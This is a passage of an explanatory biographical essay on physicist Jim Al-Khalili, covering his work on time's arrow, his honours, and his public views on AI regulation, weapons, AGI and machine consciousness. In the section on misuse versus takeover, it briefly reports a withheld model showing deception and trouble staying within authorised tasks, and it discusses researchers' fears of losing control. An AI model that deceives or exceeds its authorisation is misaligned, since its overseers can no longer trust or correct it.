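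Time does not flow in a block universe, but it can still have a direction, as the pages of a book have an order. Most physicists explain this direction by the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder in an isolated system tends to increase. Boyle (2026), in *Quantum Physicist Takes Aim at the Universe's Mysterious Arrow of Time*, reports that Al-Khalili considers entanglement and decoherence more fundamental. To measure something, one has to treat it as separate from the rest of the universe and then become entangled with it. The measuring device is so large that the resulting decoherence is irreversible. No human needs to be involved, because the air molecules around an electron can also record its state. In the book he concludes that "observing anything is what gives time its direction."

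This explanation has two weaknesses. The first is that decoherence, like the second law, runs one way only because of how the universe began, as Al-Khalili recognised in his 2024 paper with Chen. The second is that the explanation is hard to reconcile with his claim that the direction is built into time itself. If observation gives time its direction, the direction comes from what happens in the universe, and a universe in which nothing interacted would have none.

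He also told Highfield that the universe is fully deterministic, but that people have free will because they cannot see the future and must still choose. This is a form of compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true. Critics object that a choice is not free if the distant past already settled it. The block universe does not establish determinism, because a later moment can exist without following inevitably from an earlier one. Determinism also needs an interpretation of quantum mechanics, such as many-worlds, in which the apparent randomness of measurements is not fundamental.

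### The 2026 Christmas Lectures

Al-Khalili will bring the same subject to a younger audience in the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, which began in 1825. The Royal Institution (2026) says it will film his three lectures in mid-December in front of more than 400 young people and livestream them to 36 other venues. The BBC will broadcast them in late December.

The programme in the Royal Institution's *The 2026 CHRISTMAS LECTURES®* (2026) includes a 1971 experiment in which scientists flew atomic clocks around the world in both directions. The eastbound clocks lost 59 nanoseconds compared with clocks on the ground, and the westbound clocks gained 273. Slightly weaker gravity at altitude made both sets run faster. But moving clocks run slow, and an eastbound plane adds its speed to the Earth's rotation, so the eastbound clocks lost more time than they gained. A westbound plane moves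 against the rotation, so its clocks gained time from both effects.

Al-Khalili will also blow up a Christmas pudding and ask an audience member to rebuild it. This demonstrates the second law of thermodynamics well, because the ingredients can be arranged as crumbs in vastly more ways than as a pudding. He also plans to argue that quantum mechanics is what confirms time's direction, but the pudding demonstration cannot show this.

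### Honours and offices

Al-Khalili's main honours are mostly for communicating science.

| Year | Honour | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Michael Faraday Prize, Royal Society | Communicating science to the public |
| 2008 | OBE (Officer of the Order of the British Empire) | Services to science |
| 2011 | Kelvin Medal and Prize, Institute of Physics | Public engagement with physics |
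| 2016 | Stephen Hawking Medal, Starmus festival | Science communication |
| 2018 | Fellowship of the Royal Society | Substantial contributions to science |
| 2020 | Wilkins–Bernal–Medawar Medal, Royal Society | Work on the history, philosophy or social role of science |
| 2021 | CBE (Commander, a higher rank in the same order) | Services to science and public engagement |

Gresham College and the Royal Society's *Professor Jim Al-Khalili CBE HonFREng FRS* date Al-Khalili's OBE to 2007, but the official honours list appeared in June 2008. He was among the first winners of the Hawking Medal in 2016, along with the composer Hans Zimmer and the documentary *Particle Fever*.

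Scientists usually regard fellowship of the Royal Society as recognition for research, but Al-Khalili's may also reflect his other work, since the Society lists his subjects as public engagement, the history of science and science policy as well as theoretical physics.

From 2013 to 2016 he was president of the British Humanist Association, which became Humanists UK in 2017. It represents non-religious people, campaigns for a secular state and trains celebrants to conduct non-religious weddings and funerals. Al-Khalili, an atheist with a Christian mother and a Muslim father, had written in 2008 that he was "without a religious bone" in his body. But he did not treat religion and science as simply opposed, and in 2014 he gave the association's Voltaire Lecture on science and rationalism in medieval Islam.

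Al-Khalili was president of the British Science Association in 2018–2019, after serving as a trustee and vice-president. The association is a charity that tries to involve more people in science through British Science Week, an annual festival and awards for school projects. Each president serves for a year and gives an address at the festival, and Al-Khalili devoted his to artificial intelligence.

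## What he has said about artificial intelligence

Al-Khalili came to artificial intelligence as a broadcaster and has not done research on it. In 2018 he made a documentary about AI, chose AI as the subject of his presidential address and chaired public discussions. According to the Royal Society's *You and AI at the Manchester Science Festival* (2018), he hosted a panel that took questions on jobs, risks to society and whether people can train AI to make moral decisions. He discussed AI again in a government blog post in 2019 and a speech at the Vatican in 2024.

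### *The Joy of AI*

BBC Four broadcast *The Joy of AI* on 4 September 2018, the week before the address. The film covers the history of artificial intelligence up to the success of artificial neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of sums. During training, software compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the numbers in the sums to reduce the errors. Programmers therefore never write the rules the finished network follows.

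Al-Khalili found these networks impressive but limited. In Science Focus' *Exploring Artificial Intelligence with Jim Al-Khalili*, an interview about the film, he praised the "real innovation" in a move by AlphaGo, a program the London company DeepMind made to play the board game Go. The move looked silly at first, and its value became clear only much later in the game. But he also said a network can recognise a dog in a picture without having any concept of a dog.

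Wingspan Productions' film *The Joy of AI* supports him with an example in which changing a few pixels makes a computer mistake a dog for a trombone. The network has learned which patterns of pixels usually go with each label, so altering the most influential pixels can change the label it chooses, even though a person would still see a dog.

*The Joy of AI* presents AI as a tool that should improve people's lives, not replace people. According to TV Guide, BBC Four scheduled a repeat for 23 February 2026, by which time the "cutting-edge chatbot" in the film was long out of date.

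### The 2018 headlines

The day after the broadcast, Al-Khalili gave journalists a preview of his address, and some of them misreported his main point. A subheading in Computing's *UK must avoid 'fear-driven backlash' in artificial intelligence* called AI "a greater threat than climate change, poverty or terrorism". TheBlaze's *Incoming president of British Science Association claims AI bigger threat than terrorism* (2018) made a similar claim and credited the *Telegraph*.

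He had ranked subjects for discussion rather than threats. The Computing article itself quotes him as saying that a couple of years earlier he might have named climate change, terrorism or pandemics, but that now "the most important conversation we should be having is about the future of AI", because AI would dominate what happened with all the other problems, "for better or for worse". On this view, AI could be the most important subject partly because it might help to solve the others.

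In an interview with the *Financial Times*, reprinted in Payments Industry Intelligence's *Use of artificial intelligence set to face public backlash*, Al-Khalili called himself an AI optimist and estimated that AI could add $15 trillion a year to the global economy by 2030. But he thought progress was "happening too fast". He said that earlier technological revolutions had not caused mass unemployment, but that there was no guarantee this one would follow the pattern. He also asked what would stop terrorists from hacking into AI-controlled power grids, banks or military installations.

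### His case for regulation

In arguing for regulation, Al-Khalili warned that if the public became disengaged, politicians would treat AI as a lower priority and regulations might come too late. At the very least, public services would not use AI to its full potential, which might increase inequality. He told the *Financial Times* that AI would meanwhile spread "uncontrolled and unregulated" in the hands of a few increasingly powerful technology companies, at the expense of jobs, equality and transparency.

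Al-Khalili cited genetically modified food, which met strong public opposition in Britain around the turn of the millennium, as a precedent for AI. The Jersey Evening Post reports that he feared the public would come to see AI as sinister and politicians would see it as a "poison chalice".

The comparison fits the danger of a backlash better than the rest of the chain. Opponents of GM food were highly engaged, and European governments responded with strict rules and halted new approvals for about six years. Shoppers could also refuse GM food if shops labelled it, whereas it is harder to refuse AI that people don't see, such as when a bank uses it to decide on a loan.

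Late regulation can also lead to inequality in the opposite way, because public bodies without good rules may use AI too much. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to help choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and officials wrongly accused thousands of parents, many with low incomes, of fraud.

Al-Khalili's proposals were mostly about education. He wanted schools to teach about AI, though he compared changing the curriculum to "shifting a giant tanker in the middle of the ocean". He also wanted public education programmes to dispel myths about AI. He called government investment in skills and training "imperative" if the whole population was to benefit from changes in work (Laursen, 2018, *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*).

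He repeated much of this in March 2019 in the UK government's *We're a global leader in AI*. He recalled using his address to urge scientists, politicians, teachers and business leaders to make the development and use of AI more transparent, and to assure people that AI was not taking away their freedom or privacy. He also wanted young people to have a say. But he named no specific rules, and he wrote that Britain must not give up its lead.

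Al-Khalili had said six months earlier that AI was progressing too fast, but he wanted public debate to speed up rather than progress to slow down. This would work only if governments could keep pace, and in 2024 he was still asking for legal frameworks to catch up.

### Weapons and blame

Al-Khalili gave his fullest account of AI in February 2024, at a workshop of the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with the ethics of human life. The speech appears in full in the University of Surrey's *Does science need to redefine the nature of humanity* (2024). He said there was an "urgent need" to discuss international treaties on military AI. Most countries have agreed not to develop chemical or biological weapons, and he thought most AI researchers were no keener to build AI weapons than chemists and biologists were to build those.

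Governments had already been discussing autonomous weapons for about a decade. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft them. This moves in the direction he wanted, but governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

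The Chemical Weapons Convention is binding, and inspectors visit chemical plants to check that countries obey it. Autonomous weapons would be harder to inspect. Al-Khalili pointed out that drones can deliver pizza as well as bombs, and a drone that a person controls might differ only in its software from one that chooses its own targets.

He also asked who is to blame when AI goes wrong. He said that if a surgical robot has learned from its own experience, no one person is responsible for its failure. He expected people to be much less forgiving of a fatal crash by a driverless car than of one by a human driver, even if driverless cars prevented many more deaths.

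However, legal responsibility does not always depend on finding one person at fault. Three months after the speech, Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act, which makes a company or other organisation responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. The person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives.

### Misuse before takeover

In his interview with Science Focus, Al-Khalili brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines become self-aware and turn on humanity, but said people should worry more that AI was "still very dumb" and that powerful people might use it for bad ends. His reasons for putting misuse first were that technology is neither good nor evil in itself, that self-aware machines were many decades away, and that people who worked in AI were optimistic about keeping control, even of machines more intelligent than themselves.

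The claim that technology is neither good nor evil also appears in his blog post and his Vatican speech. But technology can cause harm even when neither the program nor its user is malicious. A network trained on biased records can treat people unfairly when everyone involved means well, and his surgical robot could injure a patient without anyone intending it.

Developers also have trouble making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a model that fell short of its standards, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The reported problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

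Al-Khalili had some basis in 2018 for saying that researchers were optimistic. At a public discussion that year, he asked a panel whether they could understand why people were concerned about AI. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE, 2018) reports that Professor Winfield told him superintelligence was far beyond current technology, if achievable at all, and that political misuse was a better reason for concern.

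But researchers disagreed even then. Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

By 2026, some of the strongest warnings came from inside the leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where he works on making AI systems do what people intend. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports his personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. These are individual judgements and do not show what most researchers think, but it is no longer safe to assume that experts expect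 humans to stay in control.

As Al-Khalili expected, misuse of AI has become a serious problem. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. Al-Khalili had mainly imagined criminals breaking into systems controlled by AI, whereas these attackers use AI to break into ordinary systems.

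His case for putting misuse first was reasonable in 2018, but it depended partly on AI being "very dumb", so it weakens as AI improves. Misuse and loss of control can also occur together, for instance if someone releases a system they cannot stop. In the Vatican speech he allowed for "potentially even existential threats" from AI, but did not explain what they might be or how likely he thought they were.

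### How far away is AGI?

At the Vatican, Al-Khalili defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task a human can. He said that nobody knew when it would arrive, but also that "we are still a long way from AGI" and that people should not believe the hype. If nobody knows when AGI will arrive, he cannot be that confident that it is a long way off.

He mentioned Q*, a rumoured system he expected later that year. It would combine a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but he said it would still not be "thinking" as people understand it. The project reportedly led to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in steps before answering, and this method contributed to much of the progress that followed.

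METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that in March 2025 the best models could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, public models could do the same for tasks of up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set. AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson discusses AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

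AGI as Al-Khalili defines it has still not arrived. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people. The best five averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question. Most wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception.

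These uneven results support another of his arguments, that more powerful algorithms would not be enough for human-level AI. He cited the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several kinds of intelligence, including spatial, linguistic and interpersonal. Many psychologists doubt that these are separate, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But AI models can be far better at proofs than at understanding pictures, so their success at one task is a poor guide to their performance on others.

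However, "a long way" now looks doubtful. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast could be wrong, but a policy that assumes AGI is distant is now seriously risky.

Al-Khalili also thought that developing AGI would require a better understanding of consciousness, according to the University of Surrey's *Humanity in the age of AI* (2024). AI has so far become much more capable without that understanding.

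The Vatican speech is his latest known statement of his own views on AI. In 2025 he discussed AI on *The Life Scientific* with Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, but the warning about a "digital oligarchy" in the programme's description is Lawrence's. His 2026 conversations with Highfield and Carroll were about time. It is therefore unclear whether recent progress in AI has changed Al-Khalili's mind about AGI.

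### Could a machine be conscious?

At the Vatican, Al-Khalili mentioned that a machine could do everything a person can and still have no inner experience, using the philosophers' term "zombie". Because of this possibility, progress in AI since 2024 does not refute his claim that ChatGPT was unaware of its own existence.

He is a physicalist, meaning he believes that everything, including consciousness, is physical. But he does not think studying single neurons could ever reveal consciousness. He considers it an emergent property, one that appears only when many parts act together, and compares it to the wetness of water, which no single molecule has.

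Physicists can explain much of how water flows and clings to surfaces from the forces between its molecules, but no one can yet do the same for consciousness. There is no accepted way to tell from the structure of a brain or a computer whether it is conscious.

He also thinks consciousness comes in degrees, like the brightness of a light on a dimmer switch. He considers dogs and mice conscious, and sees no sharp boundary between them and simpler animals such as spiders and flies. If so, consciousness might also appear gradually in machines as their processing becomes more complex. He said that people should prepare for this, and that he would not require a machine to reproduce or metabolise before accepting that it was conscious.

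But he was sure that ChatGPT had not reached that point. He said it did not understand its own words and was "no more self-aware than a virus". If a user goes on holiday in the middle of a conversation, he said, ChatGPT does not wonder when they will return. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist, had used the same example as a guest on the 300th episode of *The Life Scientific*, according to the BBC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

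Wooldridge also said there that nobody had ever given him a plausible account of how AI could be an existential risk. Al-Khalili did not adopt that view in his speech.

The holiday example shows only that ChatGPT is not aware of waiting. A person under general anaesthetic is not aware of waiting either, but is conscious at other times. The example does not show whether the program has any awareness while it is producing an answer.

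His other argument was that ChatGPT is "just lines of code and algorithms". This conflicts with his description, in the same speech, of consciousness as the result of software running on the hardware of the brain. If software can produce consciousness in a brain, the fact that ChatGPT is software does not show that it lacks consciousness. To show that, he would need to identify something that the brain's software does and ChatGPT's does not. A physicalist could instead argue that consciousness depends on living tissue, but Al-Khalili's openness to conscious machines suggests that he does not think so.

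He also asked ChatGPT whether it was self-aware. When it replied that it was not, he joked that it was at least honest. The reply is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots how to describe themselves and could just as easily train one to give the opposite answer.

His claim that ChatGPT lacks understanding is easier to test than his claim that it lacks awareness, if understanding means being able to explain an idea and apply it to new problems. Models have become much better at both tasks since 2024. If understanding also requires conscious experience, as he seems to assume, better performance cannot show whether a model understands.

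Al-Khalili does not expect AI to ever think or feel like a human, even if it becomes conscious. He expects machines to match human intelligence, intuition and creativity one day, but thinks people are also the product of their relationships, cultures, history and memories.
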